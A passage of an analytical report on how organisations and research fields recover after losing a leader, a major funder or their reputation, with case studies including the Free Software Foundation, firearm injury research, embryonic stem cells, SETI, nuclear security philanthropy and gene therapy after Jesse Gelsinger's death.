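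Richard Stallman's departure went differently, partly because he came back. He founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985 to promote software that users may run, study, change and share. In September 2019 he resigned from its presidency, its board and his position at MIT after a public outcry over his emails about an accusation against a late colleague in the Jeffrey Epstein case. He remained head of GNU, the free software project he had started in 1983. The foundation's staff kept it running, but the board took until August 2020 to elect a new president, Geoffrey Knauth.

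In March 2021 Stallman announced he had rejoined the board. About 3,000 people signed an open letter demanding that he and the whole board go, and roughly twice as many signed one supporting him. The software company Red Hat suspended its funding. A board member resigned, and the foundation's executive director, deputy director and chief technology officer all announced they would leave, but the board kept Stallman. That June the developers of GCC, one of GNU's most important programs, stopped requiring contributors to assign their copyright to the foundation.

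The managers who had stayed after Stallman resigned left after he returned. His return therefore seems to have done the organisation more visible damage than his departure had, although the managers may have had other reasons to go. The foundation survived and hired a new executive director, but it had lost some of its hold over the software it was set up to support. When a leader leaves in disgrace, the board has to decide whether the departure is permanent. Otherwise supporters and critics may repeat the same dispute, and a successor can't be sure of the job.

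### Groups linked through one person

Suppose ten people run a campaign and nine of them know only the organiser. The nine can reach each other only through her, so if she leaves, none of them can contact any of the others. If one of the nine leaves instead, the rest can still reach each other.

If the ten people instead form a ring, with each knowing two others, they need only one more link. If anyone leaves, the remaining nine still form a chain, though a second departure can split it in two. If each person also knows the person directly opposite, the group stays connected after any two departures.

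| Arrangement of ten people | Links | Pairs still in contact after the worst single loss (of 36) | Pairs still in contact after the worst two losses (of 28) | Average steps between two people before any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows only the organiser | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Ring | 10 | 36 | 12 | 2.8 |
| Ring with links to the person opposite | 15 | 36 | 28 | 1.9 |

Large networks show a similar pattern. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) examines networks in which a few members have very many links and most have few. These networks withstand random failures well but are extremely vulnerable to attacks on their best-connected members. In a sample of 325,729 web pages described in a later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, the network held together under high rates of random failure but broke apart abruptly once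 the best-connected 6.7% of pages were removed.

Burnout and illness may affect members more or less at random, so only one in ten departures from a ten-person group would be the organiser's. But police and hostile journalists look for the best-known person, which puts the organiser at greater risk than the other members. The organiser is also the person whose loss would hurt the group most.

The example exaggerates the damage in one respect, because people in these models never form new links. Nine real people who have met at a conference, or who can find a membership list, might regroup within a week. Giving a second person a copy of the list is therefore an easy precaution. The example also treats every link as equally good, whereas many members of the Republic of New Africa no longer trusted the people they could still reach.

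### What shared leadership costs

Spreading leadership slows a group down. In the ring, a message passes through more people than it would with a single organiser. Linking each member to the person opposite removes most of that delay, but the group then has 15 relationships to maintain instead of the nine it would have with a single organiser. The effect on decisions is larger. If a plan needs unanimous approval and each of ten people independently has a 90% chance of approving it, it will pass only 35% of the time. Majority voting avoids most of these vetoes, but ten people still have to read the plan and find time to vote.

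Outsiders also find such a group harder to deal with. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, argues that a dominant leader gives a government someone to negotiate with. A leader who can mobilise supporters or hold them back can make credible promises, as leaders did in the negotiations that ended British rule in India, communism in Poland and apartheid in South Africa. If ten people share the leadership, a minister can't be sure that an agreement with one of them binds the other nine.

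Refusing to have leaders doesn't solve the problem. Leading Change Network's *The Practice of Social Movement Leadership* cites feminist writer Jo Freeman's 1970 warning that groups that reject formal authority may still depend on self-appointed leaders who make decisions undemocratically. If a group loses one of these leaders, it may have no procedure for choosing another, because the position never officially existed. Caruso (2024), in *The leaderlessness conundrum*, lists Black Lives Matter, Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion among the movements that have fought over whether to have leaders.

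Public recognition is probably the hardest thing for a campaign to share among its staff. If ten people split a campaign's 50 interviews a year, each appears five times, and viewers may remember none of them. Donor contacts, passwords and the authority to sign contracts are much easier to share. A campaign can therefore keep one famous spokesperson and still be prepared to lose that person, if two or three colleagues already know the donors and have the legal power to act.

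## Fields that lose their funding

After a field's main funder announces its departure, the field keeps its people, ideas and contacts until organisations can no longer pay their staff. The damage therefore depends on how long organisations can operate on less income and how soon someone else starts funding them.

### How long reserves last

If an organisation whose income just covers its spending loses a share s of that income and nothing else changes, reserves worth R months of spending will last R/s months. For example, six months of reserves last ten months after a 60% loss (6 ÷ 0.6). The organisation avoids cuts only if enough new money arrives before then. If the funder keeps paying for N months after announcing its exit, the organisation has N + R/s months from the announcement.

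| Reserves, in months of spending | Months until they run out after losing 20% of income | After losing a third | After losing 60% | After losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 | 60 | 36 | 20 | 12 |

These figures are optimistic. Part of a charity's savings is often money that donors gave for one project, which it can't spend on rent. It may also owe its staff severance pay. If it has to hold back two of its six months of savings for that, the rest will last less than seven months instead of ten.

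An organisation can make its reserves last longer by cutting early. If it immediately reduces spending by a share c of the old budget, the reserves last R/(s − c) months. To last T months, it therefore needs a cut of

c = s − R/T

If the director in the 60% example expects a new grant in 18 months, a 27% cut now would keep the organisation running until then. If the director waits, everyone stays for ten months, and then the organisation must cut 60% for the remaining eight. Both plans save the same amount over the 18 months, but waiting eliminates more than twice as many jobs, and some of the people laid off won't come back when the grant arrives. If the grant comes within ten months, though, the early cut will have been unnecessary. Directors have to guess, because they rarely know when a new funder will decide.

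### Who leaves, and in what order

Some groups have no reserves to delay the cuts. *Diversifying funding was supposed to protect civil society* (Sih, Abruzzini and Wieczorek, 2026) quotes a group in Algeria whose grants all run for one year and whose stability is "only ever twelve months deep".

Managers often freeze hiring before they dismiss anyone. If 15% of staff leave in a normal year, a freeze shrinks the organisation by 15% in one year and 28% in two. Managers also can't choose who leaves during a freeze, so the organisation may lose its only statistician to another offer.

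Junior staff are likely to leave early, since they tend to have shorter contracts and less reason to wait for better times. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) gives some evidence of this from nuclear security. A few grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a funding cut can quickly undo years of recruitment.

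Senior staff then take over the juniors' work while also writing more grant applications. If only two people in an organisation can read satellite images of missile sites, the organisation loses that skill once both have left.

The lack of new entrants takes longest to show. If a field recruits nobody for six years, ten years after the freeze began it will have hardly anyone with four to ten years of experience. These are the people who would normally run projects and train newcomers, so the field can't make full use of new money straight away.

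Sih and her co-authors drew on a survey of civil society groups taken after governments cut foreign aid by more than 23% in 2025. The survey received 195 responses from over 68 countries. A third of respondents said the cuts had affected more than half of their budget. Almost half had less capacity for advocacy, and a third had less control over their own priorities. The cuts also redirected some groups, which dropped contested work to keep their remaining funders. In Indonesia, some groups could pay only half of their employees' salaries. The survey probably understates the damage, because groups that had already closed were unlikely to answer it.

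Large organisations also cut jobs. Down To Earth's *International aid groups are dealing with the pain of slashed USAID funding* reports that the charity World Vision laid off as many as 3,000 people after the United States dismantled its aid agency. Other donors sometimes offer temporary help, but the sums tend to be small. Physics Today (2026) reported that the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American foundation, gave $800,000 to 11 scientists who had lost funding, or about $73,000 each, which might pay one junior researcher for a year.

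### Firearm injuries after the Dickey Amendment

In the early 1990s, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid for research that linked gun ownership to injury and death. In 1996 Representative Jay Dickey, a Republican from Arkansas, added a rider to a spending bill with the support of the National Rifle Association. The rider barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, exactly the amount it had been spending on firearm injuries, as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* recounts.

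The rider did not prohibit research, but officials stopped funding the topic almost entirely because they couldn't be sure where research ended and advocacy began, and they had just seen Congress take away the money. By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to the NIH, the other obvious source of grants.

Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, found that gun violence received little research relative to the number of deaths it caused. Using the 30 leading causes of death in the United States, they fitted one line to predict federal research funding from death rate and another to predict the number of papers, with all three on logarithmic scales. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence research received $22 million in federal funding, 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion. Researchers published 1,738 papers on it, 4.5% of the predicted 38,897.

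These figures don't show how much of the gap the Dickey Amendment caused, because the data begin eight years after it. Injury research as a whole gets little money. Falls received even less funding relative to deaths than guns did, though no rider restricted research on falls. The Trace (2017), a news site that covers gun violence, reported that the letter's comparison with sepsis also drew criticism. Stark and Shah wrote that guns killed about as many people as sepsis but received 0.7% as much funding. They used a file that assigns each death one underlying cause, so their sepsis count leaves out many deaths in which sepsis followed another illness.

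Studies that track the number of papers over time provide better evidence of a decline. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that output rose, then fell for about a decade from the late 1990s or early 2000s, then rose again, with the same pattern in clinical, life and social sciences. *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, by Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, compared papers on young people and guns with papers on other leading causes of death. Stark and Shah summarise the result as a smaller than expected rise in firearm papers between 1991 and 2010. The comparison makes a general slowdown in medical research a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out other causes.

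The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, continued to fund studies of firearms from a criminal justice perspective. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* explains that such work concentrates on deterrence and criminal investigation, while public health researchers look more at social conditions and prevention. The loss of CDC money therefore probably shrank the field and shifted it towards policing.

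Private funders were slow to fill the gap. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician at the University of California, Davis, put more than $1 million of his own money into his gun research. Larger sums came two decades after the rider. California committed $5 million to a research centre under Wintemute in 2016. Two years later, a foundation created by the investor John Arnold and his wife Laura pledged $20 million for a national programme.

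The appropriations mattered more than the rider's wording. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, President Obama told the CDC and the NIH that they could study gun violence. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counts only three NIH studies explicitly on firearm injury in the period that followed. Congress confirmed in 2018 that the CDC could do such research and then set aside $25 million for fiscal 2020, split equally between the two agencies, but left the rider in force. According to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*, the agencies awarded more than $150 million for research on preventing firearm injuries between 2020 and 2022. The long gap in funding had left the field with badly fragmented data, useful only for narrow studies, so part of the new effort went into organising and sharing records.

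The field still depended heavily on the federal government, and about five years after the funding returned, researchers again had to worry about losing it. In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off many of the staff at the CDC's injury centre, and the Justice Department cancelled hundreds of grants, many of them for preventing community violence. The president's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed closing the centre.

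### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. The method destroys an embryo, so American politicians fought over whether taxpayers should pay for the research. In August 2001 President George W. Bush surprised both sides with a compromise that let scientists use federal grants to study existing cell lines, but not to create or study new ones. The policy did not restrict funding from states, companies or private donors.

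Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older cell lines, which made them poorly suited to treatments. Scientists who wanted to use private money to study newer lines and federal money to study older ones had to run two physically separate laboratories.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates how much this set back American science by counting the papers that cited 16 founding articles on human embryonic stem cells, year by year, in the United States and elsewhere. It does the same for founding articles on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American researchers had also made the key discovery in that field in 1998, but no rule restricted the work. The estimated effect of the policy is how much further American papers fell behind foreign ones in stem cells than in RNA interference.

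American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. It was lowest in 2003, at 40% of what the comparison predicted. Between 2004 and 2007 the average shortfall was 29%, and by 2007 the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Since the comparison field was growing too, this was close to a recovery to trend, about six years after the shock. Evidence on recessions suggests that such a recovery is unusual.

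The shortfall was very uneven. Researchers at the top 25 American universities had an average shortfall of about 33%, and after 2003 they recovered almost completely. Those at other American institutions averaged 46% and were still behind in 2007. The number of papers written jointly with foreign scientists fell only in 2001, while the number with purely American authors fell much further. The scientists who could get around the policy were mostly those with rich employers or foreign partners.

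Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, so a single rich university could raise enough to make a difference. It could hardly have done the same for cancer research, on which the NIH spent $5.5 billion in 2008. Even at Harvard, the money and separate laboratories took several years to arrange.

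The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the federal limits had increased funding by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to step in. Private funding does seem to have roughly matched federal funding in the years after the decision. State funding may have sustained the recovery, but it came too late to start it. American output had begun to recover in 2004, and the first state to pay out research grants, New Jersey, did so in December 2005. Even in 2007, scientists had received only a small part of the money that states had approved.

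The estimate of the policy's effect has weaknesses as well. Output had already fallen in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only that August and papers take months to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged researchers, particularly when the new administration put NIH applications on hold. When they used other stem cell research as a comparison, American work on human embryonic cells fell significantly behind only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor test because scientists who couldn't get human embryonic cells could switch to adult or animal ones. Some of the missing research may therefore have moved to a neighbouring topic.

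### Listening for aliens without NASA

NASA began a large radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in October 1992 and planned to spend about $100 million on it over ten years. Congress ended it a year later, after Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada campaigned against it as a waste of money. The scientists had almost no time to look for other funders.

One part of the programme examined nearby stars like the sun, and the other was to scan the whole sky. The SETI Institute, a non-profit in California that already did much of the work, took over the first part and renamed it Project Phoenix, but nobody took over the second. The institute raised money from Silicon Valley figures such as William Hewlett and David Packard, and NASA lent it the equipment. The receivers were portable, so the team shipped them to the Parkes radio telescope in Australia and resumed the search in February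 1995, 16 months after the vote. Project Phoenix observed about 800 stars before it ended in 2004.

The rescue left SETI dependent on a few rich donors. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for much of the Allen Telescope Array in northern California, which opened in 2007 with 42 of a planned 350 dishes. His money helped build the array but did not secure the funds to run it. The University of California, Berkeley, ran the site partly with state and federal money, and both sources shrank during the recession. In April 2011 the operators put the array into hibernation. A public appeal raised more than $200,000, the Air Force paid to test whether the dishes could track objects in orbit, and observations resumed in December.

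In July 2015 the technology investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Listen, which would spend $100 million over ten years on researchers and time on large telescopes. The sum matched NASA's original plan in nominal dollars, but 22 years of inflation had reduced its value to about $61 million at 1993 prices. Computing had become so much cheaper that the money still paid for far more searching than NASA's would have. SETI was well above its old level in telescope time and data, even though federal money had hardly returned.

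In 2023 the SETI Institute announced a gift of $200 million from the estate of Franklin Antonio, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm. If the institute invests the money and spends 4% a year, it will have $8 million annually whatever other donors decide. For an organisation that had twice nearly lost its search, an endowment may be worth more than a larger grant with an end date.

### The MacArthur Foundation leaves nuclear security

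Independent experts on nuclear weapons, many of them at think tanks and universities, get much of their money from private foundations. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation had funded the field since 1984. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put the foundation's grants at about $15 million a year, or 32% of the roughly $47 million from all private philanthropy. MacArthur's own estimate of its share was higher, around 45%.

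At the end of 2020, after a review, the foundation decided to leave. Persbo and Seyle (2025) report in *Reclaiming Relevance* that its board no longer thought the programme could realistically meet its goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating stocks by 2025. The foundation announced the decision early in 2021 and promised about $30 million more in final grants. The last payments went out at the end of 2023, so grantees had almost three years' notice.

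The final grants included $12.8 million of flexible support for ten core organisations. All ten looked for new funders, and nearly half found at least some replacement money. When the evaluators asked about the future, a couple of the organisations described a crisis, a couple were confident and most were anxious but hopeful.

Those interviews ended in July 2024, too early to capture the worst effects. An organisation that got a third of its income from MacArthur and had six months of reserves would not have run out of money until the middle of 2025. The foundation also commissioned the evaluation of its own exit, although the evaluators criticised the timing and called for clearer communication.

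Toma expected the field to lose about $5 million a year after 2023. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and has ties to effective altruism, planned to give about $10 million a year, or two-thirds of MacArthur's contribution. But Toma called the total misleading, because MacArthur had supported several organisations with few other major funders. A new donor might spend just as much without funding any of them. Toma predicted with "very high confidence" a massive and possibly irreversible loss of experts. The evidence so far confirms that some people left, but not how many.

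New money arrived slowly. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large funder of the field, launched a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor to distribute $10.2 million over two years. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications for the first round. The consortium funded 12 of them, for a total of $5.44 million, and announced the awards in January 2026, 25 months after MacArthur's last payments. By then, the organisation with six months of reserves would have been making cuts for about half a year.

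The consortium's $5.1 million a year fills only part of the gap that Toma predicted. The two amounts are almost equal, but some of the consortium's money comes from Carnegie and Longview, whose giving Toma had already counted. The grants are also for particular projects, and three of the 12 concern nuclear risks in space. A core organisation that used MacArthur's money to pay its accountant and senior analysts can't easily replace it with a grant to study escalation in orbit. The field has probably regained a good part of the money, but the new grants push it towards new topics and leave less for its permanent staff.

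More funding may follow. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish philanthropy, has joined the consortium. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says that a second call for proposals took place in May 2026, after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired with no successor under negotiation.

The field had also been losing funders for decades. Persbo and Seyle cite a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations left in the 2000s. A weaker source, a prediction-market question titled *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists $83.7 million in 2018 and $33.5 million in 2020, before MacArthur announced its exit. Such totals fluctuate because a multi-year grant may count entirely in the year of the award, but they are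 a reason not to blame MacArthur for the whole decline. Each earlier departure had also increased MacArthur's share of the remaining funding, which made its exit more damaging.

### Why some fields recovered sooner

| Field | Notice | Other possible funders | Legal limit | Could the work move? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm injuries | Very little | Few for about 20 years | Vague ban on promoting gun control with federal health money | Hard to move, since it needs American data | Papers fell for about a decade; dedicated federal money returned in fiscal 2020 |
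| Embryonic stem cells | None | Rich universities, companies, states, foreign partners | Precise limit on federal money for newer cell lines | Yes, to private or foreign laboratories | Rebound from 2004; close to trend by 2007 |
| SETI | Almost none | A few very rich donors | None on private money | Yes, the receivers were portable | Main search resumed in 16 months; original budget matched in cash after 22 years |
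| Nuclear security | Almost three years | Several, but fewer than before | None | Partly, but experts need contacts in government | Partial, almost three years after the last payments |

The recovery times measure different things, so only the large differences between them mean much. How much notice a field had before losing its funding is a poor predictor of its recovery. Nuclear security had by far the most notice and has recovered only in part, while stem cell research and SETI had almost none and restarted quickly. Notice still helps, because it delays the day an organisation runs out of money, and it would have helped FTX's grantees, who had none. But it can't create a funder who wants to pay for the work.

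Legal restrictions don't explain the differences in recovery well either. Federal restrictions applied to both firearm and stem cell research, yet stem cell research recovered much sooner. How clear the restrictions were may have mattered more than how severe they were. Stem cell scientists knew which cells they could use with which funding, while officials who dealt with gun research had to guess what Congress would punish, so the safest choice was to fund none of it.

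Recovery speed most closely tracks whether other funders already wanted the same work and could pay for it within a few years. Stem cell research promised new treatments, which attracted companies and patients' families. SETI cost little by the standards of technology billionaires, and several of them found it exciting. Gun research offered no product to sell and brought political trouble, so private donors mostly avoided it. Nuclear security has some committed funders, but they did not have a spare $15 million a year.

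Portability fits the four cases almost as well, and they are too few to separate the two explanations. Work that can move to another institution or country has more possible funders. All four fields also kept most of their scientific credibility. Replacing funders is likely to be harder when they leave because they have stopped believing in the work, as in the AI winters.

### One funder or five

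Funding concentration affects how bad the first loss is. Suppose one group has a single funder and another has five equal funders, and each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. On average, both groups lose 10% of their income a year, but a single departure takes all of the first group's income and only a fifth of the second's.

| Funders | Chance of losing at least one in a year | Chance of losing more than half of income | How long six months of reserves last after one departure |
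|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 6 months |
| Five, independent of one another | 41% | 0.9% | 30 months |
| Five that always leave together | 10% | 10% | 6 months, since all five leave |

With five independent funders, the group loses one much more often but has two and a half years to replace it. It also spends more time on applications and reports. Toma argues that large, flexible, multi-year grants like MacArthur's let organisations take risks that small restricted grants don't, so a group may reasonably rely on fewer funders to get them.

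A field's overall dependence on one funder can hide much higher dependence in some of its organisations. If every nuclear group had received 32% of its income from MacArthur, each with six months of reserves could have lasted almost 19 months after the last payment. If instead a third of the groups had relied entirely on MacArthur and the rest had received nothing from it, that third would have lasted six months. The field would have lost about the same amount either way, but in the second case a third of its organisations would have closed. Toma's data suggest that nuclear security was between these two cases.

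The survey that Sih and colleagues describe complicates the case for diversification as a cure. Mid-sized, locally rooted groups had the most diversified funding and were hit hardest, with 90% reporting funding cuts and 77% losing staff or reducing their programmes. This doesn't show that diversification did any harm, because these groups differ from others in many ways, including how much they depend on foreign aid. But 26 of the 34 governments in the main club of aid donors cut their budgets in the same period, so a group with grants from five of those governments was much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the middle one.

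It therefore helps to ask what could make each funder leave, as well as how many funders there are. Two foundations whose endowments are invested in the same company's shares could both have to cut their grants if its share price crashed. Today's AI safety funders face some of this risk, because their money comes largely from technology fortunes. A government grant and a private endowment are less likely to disappear together. Stem cell researchers at Harvard could raise private money after 2001 because their donors didn't share the president's objection to the work.

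## Fields discredited by a death or by misconduct

A death in a clinical trial or a case of fraud damages a field's reputation, whereas losing its main funder may not. Even researchers who were not involved may lose grants, patients and colleagues.

Blame spreads because outsiders can't inspect every laboratory. A grant reviewer who learns that one group invented its data doesn't know whether others on the same topic did the same, and may score them all lower. Researchers know this, so some leave the topic to protect their reputations even if they trust the work. Suspicion can also spread through funding, as it did to charities that had taken grants from FTX. Regulators have a better reason to examine other laboratories, because two laboratories that inject patients with the same virus expose them to the same dangers, even if both are honest.

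### What a retraction does to neighbouring papers

Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, measured how far the damage spreads in biomedicine. They started with 1,104 papers that journals had retracted (formally withdrawn) by 2009. They found related papers on the same subjects using the PubMed algorithm that also defined the subfields in the research on scientists' deaths, and excluded any that shared an author with the retracted paper. The controls were the articles printed just before and just after each related paper in the same journal issue. All of these papers had appeared before the retraction, so a later change in their citations can't reflect a change in their quality.

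The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations relative to controls, and the related papers lost 5.7%. The loss for related papers grew over the following decade, with no sign of recovery, and depended on the reason for the retraction.

| Type of retraction | Change in citations to related papers |
|---|---|
| Results still valid (for example, a journal printed the paper twice) | No clear change |
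| Results in doubt (for example, nobody could repeat them) | −8.7% |
| Results invalid, all cases | −6.2% |
| Results invalid, deliberate deception | −7.8% |
| Results invalid, honest error | No clear change |
| Results invalid, topic growing fast beforehand | −14.4% |
| Results invalid, other topics | −3.4% |

Honest errors did less harm than fraud, which suggests that scientists avoided a topic partly to protect their reputations, and not only because one of its results had collapsed. The behavior of company scientists also suggests that reputation matters. They barely reduced their citations to related papers (0.6%, against 5.3% for academics), presumably because they care less about their standing among professors and more about whether a product is possible.

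Fraud might instead be a sign that a line of work has no future, or that other fraud remains undiscovered. Azoulay and colleagues think the larger losses in fast-growing topics count against both explanations, though they can't rule either out. The argument isn't decisive, since fast-growing topics may also be where cheating is most tempting.

Retractions harmed new work more than old work. After a retraction for invalid results, the number of new papers on the topic fell by about 27%, and NIH funding fell by about 74%. The funding figure is less reliable because it counts a grant only if a related paper followed within three years, so a fall in papers automatically lowers it. After a star scientist's death, by contrast, outsiders made up for the lost papers.

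The damage fell mainly on the papers closest to the retracted one and on those less than about four years old. Earlier papers that the retracted work had cited gained 6.1%, perhaps because researchers who stayed in the field went back to its older foundational work.

Scientists can also avoid work that later proves sound. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. His paper was retracted within a year, and South Korea cut back its investment in stem cells for five years. Researchers elsewhere also avoided related methods, including parthenogenesis, in which an unfertilised egg starts to develop. In late 2007 a Harvard group showed that some of Hwang's lesser claims had been useful clues to such methods.

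### Jesse Gelsinger's death

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells. The gene's carrier, called a vector, is usually a disabled virus. By 1999 researchers had been running trials for a decade with little convincing evidence that patients benefited, so the field was already falling short of its predictions.

James Wilson directed the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and was one of the best-known researchers in the field. His team was testing a treatment for ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The vector was an adenovirus, a relative of the cold virus. *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* describes the trial's six groups of three or four people, with the dose rising 300-fold from the first group to the last.

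Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, had a mild form of the disease and controlled it fairly well with diet and drugs. He received the highest dose. *Fatal systemic inflammatory response syndrome in a ornithine transcarbamylase deficient patient* (Raper, Chirmule and colleagues, 2003) reports that about 18 hours later he had jaundice and an altered mental state, which none of the first 17 participants had shown. His immune system had reacted severely to the virus, and his organs failed. He died on 17 September 1999, four days after the infusion.

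*CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two rhesus monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests. Jesse's father, Paul, wrote in *Seeking justice for my son* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) that nobody had told the family that monkeys had died.

Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American drug trials, found serious faults in how the team had run the study. *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* lists them:

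- The team had not reported important safety information to regulators.
- Its process for obtaining patients' consent was inadequate.
- It had enrolled ineligible patients.
- It had changed the protocol before the ethics board approved the change.

Critics also pointed to the researchers' financial interest in a good result. In January 2000 the FDA stopped all of the institute's human trials. The Gelsingers sued that September and settled in November. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case*, the Justice Department later alleged that the study had continued after side effects in earlier patients should have ended it. In February 2005 Penn agreed to pay $517,496 and its partner, Children's National Medical Center in Washington, agreed to pay $514,622, as Relias Media's *Settlement reached in Gelsinger death* reports. Neither institution admitted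 the allegations.

Some of the suspicion of other laboratories was justified. When the NIH asked for overdue safety reports on adenovirus trials, it found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. Many of those events were unrelated to the treatment, but outsiders couldn't have known that without the reports.

### A plateau in trials

The number of new gene therapy trials worldwide stopped growing after 1999 but did not collapse. Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, counted 117 in 1999, 120 in 2008 and 163 in 2015, with a dip from 2009 to 2012. Rett Syndrome Research Trust's *3900 Trials and Counting* (2025), which summarises a later review, puts the average between 1999 and 2012 at about 100 a year, about 15% below the 117 counted in 1999, and the peak at 246 in 2020. The number of new trials briefly returned to its 1999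 level after nine years, but lasting growth began only after about 13.

It is harder to judge whether the field returned to its earlier growth trend, because it had grown from one trial in 1989 to 117 ten years later, and no field could have kept up that pace for long.

Hanna and colleagues attribute the dips to published reports of harm to patients, but financial downturns could also explain the timing. Biotechnology shares crashed in 2000, about six months after Gelsinger's death, and the later dip came just after the 2008 financial crisis. The setback was also partly limited to the United States. In Britain the number of gene therapy trials tripled in 2000, though from a small base, according to Clinica's *GTAC (Gene Therapy Advisory Committee) reports state of UK gene therapy R&D*.

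The worldwide total also obscures a change in where trials took place. By the end of 2015, the United States had hosted about 1,560 of the 2,335 trials in the main database. By March 2023, it had hosted 2,054 of 3,900, according to AJMC's *An Updated Snapshot of Gene Therapy Clinical Trials Worldwide* (2024). That is about 70 new American trials a year, hardly more than in the plateau years, when the United States hosted two-thirds of the roughly 100 trials started annually worldwide. China added more over the same period, about 590 trials. The American figure is somewhat low because the database lists multi-country trials separately, and many Chinese trials never publish results. Even so, much of the recovery took place outside the country where the scandal had happened.

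### Leukaemia in the French trials

In 2000 a French team reported the first clear success of gene therapy against a genetic disease. The patients were children with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID), who are born without a working immune system. Doctors removed each child's blood stem cells, used a retrovirus to insert the missing gene and returned the cells.

A treated child developed a leukaemia-like illness in August 2002, and a second case followed. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that in January 2003 the FDA halted all American trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. Its advisers met in late February to discuss safeguards, and it eased the ban in April. Five patients in this trial and similar ones eventually developed leukaemia, and one died.

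Researchers traced the cancers to the retrovirus, which inserts its gene into the patient's DNA. In these patients, the gene had landed near *LMO2*, which can drive cancer when switched on. Knowing the mechanism, researchers could look for vectors less likely to activate neighbouring genes. Regulators could also weigh the danger against a benefit, since the treatment had given many children working immune systems and the alternatives also carried serious risks. Gelsinger's trial had produced no benefit, and his disease had been under control.

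The French case also suggests that regulators will let risky work continue if they trust the people doing it. But the French team's work was also beneficial, so the case doesn't show how much trust mattered on its own.

### New vectors and James Wilson

Researchers increasingly turned to two other vectors, adeno-associated virus (AAV) and lentivirus. AAV, a small virus not known to cause disease, mostly leaves the gene it delivers outside the patient's chromosomes. Lentiviral vectors still insert genes into the chromosomes, but later designs were less likely to activate cancer genes. The switch was gradual. Of all trials up to 2015, 22% had used adenovirus and 19% retrovirus, compared with 7% for AAV and 6% for lentivirus.

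Wilson became a leading figure in the change. The FDA moved in late 2000 to disqualify him from clinical research. *FDA seeks to disqualify Penn researcher* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000) quotes a bioethicist who called this a "death penalty, of sorts, for researchers". But Wilson kept his post at Penn and returned to laboratory work, where his group discovered new types of AAV, including AAV8 and AAV9. *Gene therapy pioneer James Wilson uses CRISPR/Cas9 to target liver disease* (Fierce Biotech) describes how the company ReGenX, later Regenxbio, licensed the technology and passed it on to other firms. In 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that uses AAV9.

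The restrictions therefore redirected Wilson's research without ending his career. He had worked on AAV before 1999, so the restrictions may only have sped up a change he would have made anyway. His return to public debate was less smooth. As editor of the journal *Human Gene Therapy*, he wrote about fixing informed consent in an issue that did not mention his own part in the Gelsinger case. The Scientist's *Fixing gene therapy trials* records the objection to this omission. The field could use his vectors without trusting his views on ethics, because other laboratories could test the vectors.

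The first Western approval came in 2012, when the European Union authorised Glybera, an AAV treatment for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. (China had approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003.) Hanna and colleagues suggest that Glybera encouraged investors, but it was weak evidence to offer sceptics. Regulators approved it on incomplete data under special rules for rare diseases, and the French health authority declined to recommend it because the clinical benefit was insufficient. Its maker wanted about €1.1 million per patient.

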